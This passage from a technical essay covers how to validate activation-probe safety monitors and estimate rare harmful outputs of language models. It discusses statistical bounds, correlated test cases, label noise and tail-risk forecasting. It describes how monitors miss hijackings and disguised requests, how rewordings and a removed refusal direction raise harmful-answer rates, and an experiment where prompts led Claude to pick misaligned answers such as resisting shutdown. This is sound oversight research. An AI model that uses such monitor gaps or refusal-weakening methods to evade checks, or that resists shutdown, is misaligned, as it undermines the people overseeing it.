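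These two results are compatible because the AUROC measures how well single attempts are ranked, while an alarm applies to a case of ten attempts. To stay within the false-alarm limit, Gao had to set the threshold at the second-highest score among 100 harmless calibration cases, each given the score of its highest-scoring harmless attempt. No harmful attempt in the test exceeded that threshold. At the 5 percent threshold, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 hijackings with one attempt per case and 2 of 38 with ten.

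The hijacking results are less certain than the others. Before running the test, Gao had required at least 40 harmful cases but got 38, so the audit labels the evidence insufficient. The few hits at the 5 percent threshold all came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the text monitor flagged 14.3 percent of harmless cases, compared with 2.7 percent overall. At the 10 percent threshold, false alarms went well over the limit. The web setting had too few harmless calibration cases to set any threshold.

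Adding activations to the text monitor did help in two settings. At the 5 percent threshold, it raised recall by 26.5 percentage points for high-stakes inputs (95 percent confidence interval 15.3 to 42.7) and by 10.6 points for refusals (7.5 to 13.9). For refusals, the combined monitor also raised fewer false alarms than the text monitor. Of the 969 requests in the refusal test, 207 were also in the training data, but the gain was still 8.3 points on requests that were in neither the training nor the calibration data.

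In principle, activations contain no information that is missing from the text, because the model computes them from it. The gains therefore show that some of that information was easier for probes to use in the activations than for these particular monitors to use in the text. A better text monitor might close the gap, though it could need far more compute.

Gao also trained a refusal monitor to do well at low false-positive rates instead of over the whole ROC curve. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 percent threshold recall rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent and false positives fell from 8.7 to 6.7 percent. This was an exploratory test on data whose results Gao had already seen. The same method failed at the 5 percent threshold, where recall dropped to 57.4 percent.

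### Three levels of claim

Gao sorts claims about activation monitors into three levels, each with stricter requirements than the one before.

1. Representation accessibility means that the activations contain a usable signal. The evidence is a good ranking of new cases by a probe whose design the researchers settled beforehand.
2. Restricted predictive value means that activations also improve on a competitive monitor that has the same visible information at the same moment. The estimate of the improvement must allow for related cases in the data.
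3. Alarm-policy validity means that the complete decision rule works. Researchers must fix the way of combining scores and the threshold on independent data, then meet the error limits on a test with enough failures. They must also check that the calibration and test data match, and state what alarms and misses cost.

The high-stakes and refusal monitors reached the second level. The monitors in the other two settings stayed at the first because activations gave no clear improvement over text. None reached the third. Gao had also required at least 80 percent recall at both thresholds, which no monitor achieved. That figure was chosen for this audit, and other uses may need more or less. Even if an alarm policy is valid, a separate experiment is needed to show that stopping the model after an alarm improves the outcome.

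### Turning "99.99 percent accurate" into a claim someone can check

"99.99 percent accurate" doesn't reach even the first level, because it doesn't identify what the monitor detects or what it counts. Gao lists eight fields that a claim must include. The last column gives made-up entries for a monitor that checks the invented service for requests for help making a nerve agent.

| Field | What it settles | Invented entry |
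|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor should detect | Requests for help with making a nerve agent |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations could see | The full conversation up to that point |
| Identity | What may not appear in both training and test data | The same user, or a reworded copy of the same request |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the score | Before the user sees any of the response |
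| Unit | What one alarm interrupts | One exchange of 1,000 tokens |
| Comparator | What the probe has to beat | A text classifier trained on the same examples |
| Calibration | How and on what data the developer sets the threshold | Separate recent traffic, with the threshold fixed before the test |
| Cost | What the monitor and its mistakes cost | 0.1 percent more computation, and one blocked answer per false alarm |

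With these entries, the developer could claim that, on 1,000-token exchanges from this service, the monitor flags at most 1 in 10,000 harmless exchanges and at least 99 percent of requests for help making a nerve agent. The developer could add that the monitor does this before the user sees any of the response, using a threshold fixed in advance on separate traffic, and that its recall is at least 5 percentage points higher than that of a text classifier trained on the same examples, at the same false-positive rate.

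A tester could disprove any part of this. The rule that never raises an alarm and monitor B, which catches only 1 percent of harmful exchanges, would both fail on recall. The probe with 99.99 percent accuracy per token would exceed the limit on false positives if its errors were independent. Monitor A would meet both error limits, but it would still have to beat the text classifier.

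## How many test cases a claimed error rate needs

Although one bad test can refute a claim of a low error rate, a good result supports the claim less than it seems to. Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless exchanges. A monitor that flags 1 harmless exchange in 10,000 would get this result about 90 percent of the time, and one that flags 1 in 1,000 would still get it about 37 percent of the time.

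### The zero-error bound

Let α be an error rate that the tester wants to rule out. If the test cases are independent, a monitor with that error rate gets through m of them without an error with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. The tester chooses a small number δ and makes m large enough to bring this probability down to δ or less. Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

If the monitor then makes no errors, the test rules out an error rate of α or more at confidence 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 the confidence is 95 percent, so a monitor with an error rate of α or more would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. The chance that this particular monitor's error rate is below α also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent.

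For small α, ln(1 − α) is almost exactly −α, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the tester needs about 3/α cases. If m cases produce no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/m. At 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If the monitor makes a few errors, the tester can still rule out an error rate of α, but needs more test cases. The test must be large enough that a monitor with error rate α would make that many errors or fewer at most 5 percent of the time.

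| Error rate to exclude, at 95% confidence | Cases needed, no errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

One error raises the number of test cases needed by nearly 60 percent, and two errors more than double it. The tester should fix the size of the test in advance, because extending it after every error and stopping as soon as the results look good gives a bad monitor extra chances to pass.

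The same arithmetic applies to thresholds. The earlier calibration example allowed 20 alarms in 2,000 harmless sessions, which meets the 1 percent limit in the sample, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.45 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at most 1 percent, the developer could allow only 12 alarms. The smaller the calibration set, the further the observed rate must be below the target. To certify a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, Gao could allow no alarms in a set of 69 harmless cases, one in a set of 100, and 11 in a set of 372.

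The usual formula for error bars is unreliable when a test finds few or no errors, because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed error rate. A test with no errors gets an error bar of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases, but when errors are rare, even a much larger test may contain only one or two. When a text classifier flagged none of their 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, Alfano and colleagues used an interval that still works with zero errors, which gave an upper limit of 0.12 percent for the rate of false alarms.

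### Harmless cases are plentiful and failures are not

The invented service handles 29,956 exchanges in less than three seconds, and 3 million in under five minutes. Almost all are harmless, so there are enough cases to test even a false-positive rate of one in a million.

To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful exchanges, a tester needs 29,956 harmful exchanges, and the monitor has to catch every one. If one exchange in a million is harmful, finding that many takes about 30 billion exchanges. That is about a month of traffic for a service with a billion exchanges a day, but 82 years for a service with a million a day.

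Even at the larger service, someone would have to find those harmful exchanges without relying on the monitor, because its alarms don't include the ones it missed. With 99 percent recall, reviewers would have to read about 100 million exchanges the monitor had passed, on average, to find one miss.

An operator who wants to limit the number of misses per year needs the same number of years' worth of failures for the test, however much traffic the service has. If F failures occur in a year and the operator wants to show that the monitor misses fewer than T of them on average, the test has to rule out a miss rate of T/F. That takes about 3F/T failures with none missed, or about 3/T years' worth. For an average of one miss a year, the test needs about three years' worth of failures. For the nerve-agent example, where the operator wanted at most a 1 percent chance of any miss in a year, it needs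 about 300 years' worth.

### Making failures for the test

Developers therefore produce harmful cases themselves, and language models now generate many of them. Alfano and colleagues had one act as the attacker. Given a harmful objective, it sent messages to the target model, and could alter what the target's tools returned or go back to an earlier point and try another approach. It achieved 84 of 100 objectives within 256 queries each, compared with 54 for an older automated method. At that rate, a developer could collect 30,000 successful attacks without much trouble.

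The zero-error bound applies only to the population the cases came from. If a monitor catches all 29,956 attacks from one generator, the tester can conclude that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of that generator's attacks. Real attackers may prefer other methods or goals. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe performed worse on deployment data than on their own synthetic data at the same thresholds.

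Many generated attacks are also variations on a few ideas. In the replay of recorded attacks on the Beam model, the successful attacks covered 77 kinds of harmful behaviour. The Iris probe missed 6.8 percent of the attacks, but the misses were spread over 16 of the 77 behaviours, or 21 percent. The 21 percent figure is more relevant for an attacker who will keep trying until something works.

Generated attacks are good at finding weaknesses, because a single miss proves that a gap exists. They can also support a modest claim, such as 99 percent recall on a specified family of attacks, which takes only 299 independent cases with none missed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defends adversarial testing because it has found real vulnerabilities and led to real improvements. It also concludes that below a certain failure rate, no benchmark of feasible size is enough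 to certify a system, and that developers should use other kinds of evidence.

### A million tokens from 1,000 conversations

Errors at neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so a conversation's second token adds less information than its first. If a tester runs the probe on 1,000 harmless conversations of 1,000 tokens each and gets no false alarms, the 3/m shortcut limits the per-token rate to 3 in a million. That limit is probably too low, because it treats the million token verdicts as independent.

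Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. Let b be the number of tokens in each conversation and ρ the correlation between errors at two tokens of the same conversation. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if every token in a conversation gets the same verdict. Then

effective cases = m ÷ (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Effective cases | Upper limit after a test with no errors |
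|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| 0.01 | about 91,000 | 0.0033% |
| 0.1 | about 9,900 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | about 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

A correlation of just 0.01 wipes out 91 percent of the sample. The tester can't read ρ off the results either, because a test without errors contains no information about how errors cluster. (Strictly, the formula describes the uncertainty of an average, so its use with the zero-error bound is a rule of thumb.)

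Counting conversations rather than tokens is safer. If 1,000 independent conversations produce no alarm, then at 95 percent confidence fewer than 0.3 percent of such conversations would produce one, no matter how the tokens within each conversation are related. A service that acts on whole conversations needs the per-conversation rate anyway.

When a test does contain errors, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends "clustered" standard errors, which widen the error bars more when the results within each group of questions are more similar. These work less well on small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* compared several methods on simulated tests with grouped questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

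Whole conversations can be related too, for example if one user wrote many of them or they share a template. Gao's web-agent test had 2,237 scored steps, but they came from 173 runs, and only 28 task templates had harmless runs. The calibration set had 23 such templates. Certifying even a 10 percent false-alarm rate takes 29 templates, so Gao set no threshold for that test.

Engineers have seen the same pattern in ordinary software, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews the reasons. The inputs that make a program fail often lie close together, so a program that starts receiving inputs from such a region tends to keep receiving them and fail repeatedly. A failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and cause more failures. A test set with no inputs from the region will miss the failures there, however many cases it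 has. For example, a probe that fails whenever someone calls chemical reagents "food flavorings" would get a perfect score on any test set without that disguise.

### Labels that are wrong more often than the probe

All of this assumes that the tester knows which of the probe's verdicts are errors. In practice, the tester compares the verdicts with labels from people or another language model, and those labels also contain mistakes.

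Suppose a probe is wrong on 1 exchange in 10,000 and the labels are independently wrong on 1 in 100. In a test of a million exchanges, the probe makes 100 mistakes and the labels contain 10,000. They disagree on about 10,098 exchanges, while a perfect probe would disagree with the same labels on about 10,000. Chance moves the count by about 100 in either direction, so a tester could hardly tell the two probes apart. Subtracting the expected label errors doesn't solve the problem, because the tester would have to know their rate very precisely. If the rate were 1.01 percent instead of 1 percent, a perfect probe would disagree with the labels on about 10,100 exchanges, nearly the same count as the imperfect probe produces at 1 percent.

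Much smaller label errors are enough to ruin a measurement of recall. If the labels wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, they would mislabel about 100,000 exchanges a day on the invented service, which has only 1,000 that really are harmful. A probe that flagged 990 of the harmful exchanges and correctly did not flag the mislabelled ones would appear to have a recall of about 1 percent.

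Testers can recheck the disagreements more carefully. In the first example, they would recheck about 10,000 exchanges instead of a million and find nearly all the errors, provided the probe's mistakes are unconnected to the labeller's. But a probe trained on labels made in the same way, as Iris was, can share the labeller's mistakes, and testers would miss those because they recheck only the disagreements. Alfano and colleagues also excluded chunks without a clear label from the evaluation, so their error rates don't cover the cases that were hardest for the labelling model to classify.

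Acting on an alarm can make it harder to tell whether the alarm was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned move. If the monitor allows the move, the recorded outcome usually shows whether it was safe. But if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on their simulation. The same difficulty arises when a monitor blocks a language model's answer before the model has written it.

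### What safety engineers concluded about very low failure rates

Aircraft designers ran into these limits decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take about 114 years.

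Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid this much testing. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. For one program with published failure data, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of the three fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, Knight and Leveson found many more shared failures than independence would predict. Engineers would need the same impossible amount of testing to show that shared failures are rare enough.

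Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to about 16 months. Probes seem to fit this exception, since a developer can replay stored conversations at high speed, but real failures and correct labels are still scarce. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say much the same about software in general. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt is now whether the simulation and the judge of right and wrong answers can be trusted.

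Their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, has a simple result for an assessor who begins with no particular belief about the system. After a time t₀ without a failure, the chance of a further time t without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. If the invented monitor caught every harmful exchange for a month, it would have an even chance of missing at least one in the following month, and a 1 in 13 chance of missing none in the next year.

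*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes aviation's required failure rate of one in a billion as a target for the safety argument, not a rate that anyone has measured directly. British nuclear guidance instead told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini have since objected to treating such numbers as a universal limit, because they think the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

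### Adding evidence from outside the test

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how other evidence changes the amount of testing needed. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, the zero-error bound requires 275 million miles without a fatality. If engineers are already 90 percent confident, from the car's design and verification, that it is 100 times safer than human drivers, the requirement falls to 69 million miles. If they are only 10 percent confident, the requirement rises to 476 million.

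The method assumes the worst that is compatible with the engineers' stated belief. Applied to the invented monitor, the claim might be a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, and the prior belief a 90 percent chance that the rate is at most 1 in a million. In the worst case, the other 10 percent of the probability belongs to a miss rate just above 1 in 10,000. The odds in the monitor's favour start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which is 95 percent. Each harmful exchange that the monitor catches multiplies the odds by

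0.999999 ÷ 0.9999 ≈ 1.0001

so it takes about 7,500 catches in a row, a quarter of the 29,956 that the zero-error bound demands. Starting from 10 percent confidence, it takes about 52,000.

This reduction in testing is justified only if the belief behind it is. Zhao and colleagues consider cars with a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means. But a probe learns its direction from examples, and nobody can check it line by line. The selected Gemini probe and Iris also each missed more than 1 in 20 harmful cases. A 90 percent belief that a new probe misses fewer than one in a million would therefore be very hard to defend.

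A failure also adds more to the required testing when the assessor starts with a strong prior belief. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the car has a single fatal accident. An assessor with the 90 percent belief then needs 3.88 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 fatal accidents per billion miles, while one who began by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion.

The kind of error also affects whether further testing can support a claim. Salako and Muhammad imagine a car monitor that reaches 95 percent confidence and then fails once. If the assessor records only that a failure occurred, further testing can restore that confidence. If the assessor has the same prior beliefs but records that the failure was a miss, further testing may never restore it. Those beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor makes only false alarms, in which case a single miss proves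 that this monitor isn't good. Leaving out the kind of error therefore makes the monitor look better than it should. When the kind of error is recorded, further testing can restore confidence only if the assessor can justify assuming that even a good monitor makes each kind of error at some minimum rate.

A good track record adds less confidence than people tend to expect. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula that puts a development method's chance of succeeding again at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) if it has succeeded in all n of its previous projects and the assessor has no other information. After ten successes, that is about 92 percent. They also considered mathematical proofs, which apply to a description of the system and can miss ways reality differs from that description.

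Changing the design of the whole system is more promising. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions in separate, simple parts, and arranging the surroundings so that complex software doesn't need extreme reliability. For example, ordinary program code can stop an AI agent from sending more than $500 in one payment. Engineers can inspect and test that code directly, and the limit holds however often the probe misses a fraud.

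## Estimating failures rarer than any test has shown

A monitor's precision and the number of failures it misses both depend on the base rate, and the invented service's rate of one in a million is only an assumption. A developer would have to estimate how often the model itself gives a harmful answer. If the true rate is one in a million, a test of 1,000 exchanges will contain no harmful answers 99.9 percent of the time. By the zero-error bound, finding none is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 percent, or 3 million harmful answers a day. Researchers have tried to narrow this range by measuring how close the model came to failing in the exchanges where it didn't fail.

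### How close each query comes to failing

A model can give different answers to the same query because software usually picks each next token at random according to the model's probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one such answer shows a given behaviour. A tester cannot tell from a single harmless answer whether that probability is one in 1,000 or one in a billion.

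Small elicitation probabilities seem to be common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it instead generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

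Another language model judged these answers, and it can make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, it would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests. But it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9 percent of requests to Olmo, so its mistakes can't explain most of the Llama result unless it was much less accurate on Llama's answers.

If the model answers n queries once each, the expected number of harmful answers is the sum of their elicitation probabilities:

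expected harmful answers = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

A few queries can dominate this sum. One query with a probability of 0.5 adds as much as 500,000 queries at one in a million each. Jones and colleagues therefore concentrate on the largest values, and forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold, such as 0.5.
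- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when every single query has a low probability, because small values add up over many queries.

### From 1,000 queries to a billion

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. With 1,000 test queries, a developer can estimate Q(100) and, roughly, Q(1,000). For a service with a billion queries a day, the developer also needs values such as Q(1,000,000) and has to extrapolate them.

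Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score can be any number, so extending it never produces a probability above 1. They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. The team assumes the Gumbel family, for which the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score is close to a straight line:

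ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. By definition, a share of 1/n lies above the score for Q(n), so the left side is −ln n and

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

Here a is negative, so the score rises with n. Converting the score back to a probability gives Q(n).

If we write Q(n) as 10⁻ᵏ, each tenfold increase in n multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries from the invented service, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. As n rises from 100 to 1,000, k falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. This example uses two points to keep the arithmetic short, but the real method uses ten.

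| One query in | k | Elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% | forecast |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 45% | forecast |

Averaging over the whole fitted curve gives a base rate of about 1.3 in a million, or roughly 1,330 harmful answers a day. Nearly two-thirds would come from the riskiest 1 in 10,000 queries, and only about one test in ten would include even one such query.

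Small errors in the test can greatly change the forecasts. If the value for one query in 1,000 were 0.000063 instead of 0.0001, the daily forecast would fall from 1,330 to about 750. The share of queries with an elicitation probability above 0.5 would fall from 1 in 2.4 billion to 1 in 24 billion.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse by having a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests write 100,000 queries on each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They fitted the line to 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. The models they tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku.

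In a second set of experiments, the team used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They measured how often each prompt led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer, such as resisting a shutdown, to multiple-choice questions. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

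The published errors are averages in powers of ten, which the table converts to factors.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned answers, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned answers, behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

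The bell curve did so badly on behaviour frequency because it mostly reflects ordinary queries, and a moderate error in the tail becomes a huge error in how often a query crosses the threshold. The line was much better but still rough. For worst-query risk in the misuse tests, 72 percent of its forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands. The line underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

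Errors of this size affect both a monitor's precision and the number of harmful answers it misses. Suppose the forecast of 1,330 harmful answers a day is wrong by a factor of 19, the average error for aggregate risk. The true number could then be about 70 or about 25,000. With 70 harmful answers a day, Monitor A, which has 99 percent recall and raises 100,000 false alarms a day, would have a precision of 0.07 percent and miss about 260 harmful answers a year. With 25,000, its precision would rise to 20 percent, but it would miss about 92,000 a year.

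Most of the misuse results also rely on the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, which the team could calculate in a single pass through the model. Measuring an elicitation probability of one in a million by sampling would take millions of answers per query. Many other sentences would reveal the same information, so the probability of one sentence can be far below the real risk.

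A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked each for the keyword. In cases where no query in the evaluation had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but one in the larger set did, the forecasts predicted that the larger set would contain such a query 75 percent of the time.

### Sampling from a less safe copy of the model

Angell and colleagues make elicitation probabilities cheaper to measure. Their method, importance sampling, draws answers from an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration:

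estimated p = average of h(y) × P(y) ÷ P′(y)

Here y is an answer from the altered model, and h(y) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. P(y) and P′(y) are the probabilities of that answer under the original and altered models. If 30 percent of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.03 percent.

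For harmful requests, the team alters the model by partly removing one direction from its activations as it runs. Activations for harmful and harmless requests differ along this direction, which is much like the one a linear probe reads. Removing part of it weakens the model's tendency to refuse. Removing too much would produce answers that the original model would hardly ever give, which makes the correction unstable. The team therefore blends the token probabilities of the original and altered models, or lets the altered model write only the opening of the answer. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the settings.

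The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have a 95 percent chance of containing no failures. The method also worked for estimating how often harmless questions lead to flattery or made-up facts. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

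The team then had Grok-3 reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model. Some rewordings changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 percent. Ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of a sample of the original requests and to 61 percent of their riskiest rewordings.

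These 7,725 rewordings also served as a test on unseen queries. Angell and colleagues put 30 percent of them in an evaluation set and used it to predict the highest elicitation probability among queries from the other 70 percent. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a probability of at most τ, the predicted chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The predictions were close to the results, but the test was easy. A random split puts versions of nearly every request in both sets, and the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any τ above the highest value in the evaluation, however large n is, so it can't replace the extreme-value fit for a service a million times larger than the test. Better elicitation probabilities could still improve that fit.

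### Searching for rare inputs or extrapolating from activations

Earlier work treated the queries as random and the model's answer to each query as fixed. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare token. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish or Python tokens. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion samples, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the rare token.

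Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the token, make such inputs more common in the sample, and correct for the change, as in importance sampling on answers. Two others record the activations from ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to them, and calculate how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would choose the rare token. These two don't need to find an input that produces it.

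The better of the extrapolation methods splits each activation into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every such component with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The resulting estimate is correct only if the component and the remainder are independent.

Searching worked better in these experiments, but Wu and Hilton still saw promise in extrapolation because a search can fail completely when the dangerous inputs are hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

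*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark and found more mixed results. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula doesn't work when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Without the adjustment, the search methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, while the better extrapolation method tended to overestimate.

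Parulekar and Liu added a method that breaks a rare event into more common steps. A one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the token and generates new ones near them. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was the most accurate on two of the three models and nearly tied for first on the other. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older extrapolation method did better because it erred on the high side. All these results come from tiny models, and some of the activations the new method generates may not correspond to any possible text.

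In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) later applied importance sampling to equally rare events in larger models. They retrain a copy of the model to make the event more common, using a related signal such as the probability of a delete command. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with reference probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the setting where they could best check the results, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even with training included.

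Yang and colleagues also explain how importance sampling can fail without any visible sign. Suppose a model can delete a database in two equally likely ways, and the altered copy makes only one of them more common. A few hundred samples will probably include only that way, so the estimate will be about half the true value. Repeated runs will give similar answers, which makes the estimate look precise. The same doubt applies to the smallest estimates from Angell and colleagues, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. They checked only 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which is too few to confirm a rate that low.

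### When the tail changes shape

The forecast for the invented service assumes that the line through the highest scores stays straight far beyond the test. Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is an increase of six orders of magnitude. They argue that a larger deployment needs only slightly more extrapolation on the same graph. But they acknowledge that a line fitted to ten scores is noisy and that a small evaluation may not reach the extreme tail. In their experiment with sampled answers, many of the curves were close to straight, but not all.

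The team chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy. A model's prediction error falls in a regular way with more training, and the team suggests that searching more queries for the worst one is a similar kind of optimisation. This makes a straight line plausible for queries of one general kind.

A separate group of queries might not follow the pattern. Suppose one query in 100,000 on the invented service uses a jailbreak that always works. These queries would produce 10,000 harmful answers a day on top of the 1,330 forecast. A 1,000-query test would have only a 1 percent chance of including any of them, and the scores of the other queries contain no information about the jailbreak.

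The forecast also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show how much such estimates depend on the distribution of queries. They generated random prompts with a small language model and estimated how often each tested model would respond with at least 20,000 tokens. Like Parulekar and Liu, they estimated the rare event through a series of more common steps, but they needed only the model's answers, so they could test closed models. The estimates were 1.3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 0.03 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the two models ran at different reasoning settings.

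For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated failure probability was 54.5 percent with prompts based on the model's own vocabulary and 0.93 percent with prompts based on a small Qwen model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues conclude that a failure probability depends on both the model and the set of prompts. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often real users will see the behaviour.

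Jones and colleagues leave the problem of changing queries to later work. They expect past traffic to represent future traffic well enough for many risks, and suggest that developers build evaluations from past traffic or small trial releases. They also acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it. They suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and update the forecast. If users gradually drift towards riskier queries, the highest probabilities should rise before failures become common, but measuring them would give no warning of an attacker who arrives with a prompt that already works.

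## Checking that a tested error rate holds in deployment

A monitor's threshold, like the forecasts of rare failures, depends on future traffic resembling past traffic. If users later ask different things, or the company updates the model, the scores change but the threshold stays the same. The share of harmless exchanges that score above it can then be much larger or smaller than the developer intended.

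### How a small shift multiplies a small rate

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of spread). For a threshold T,

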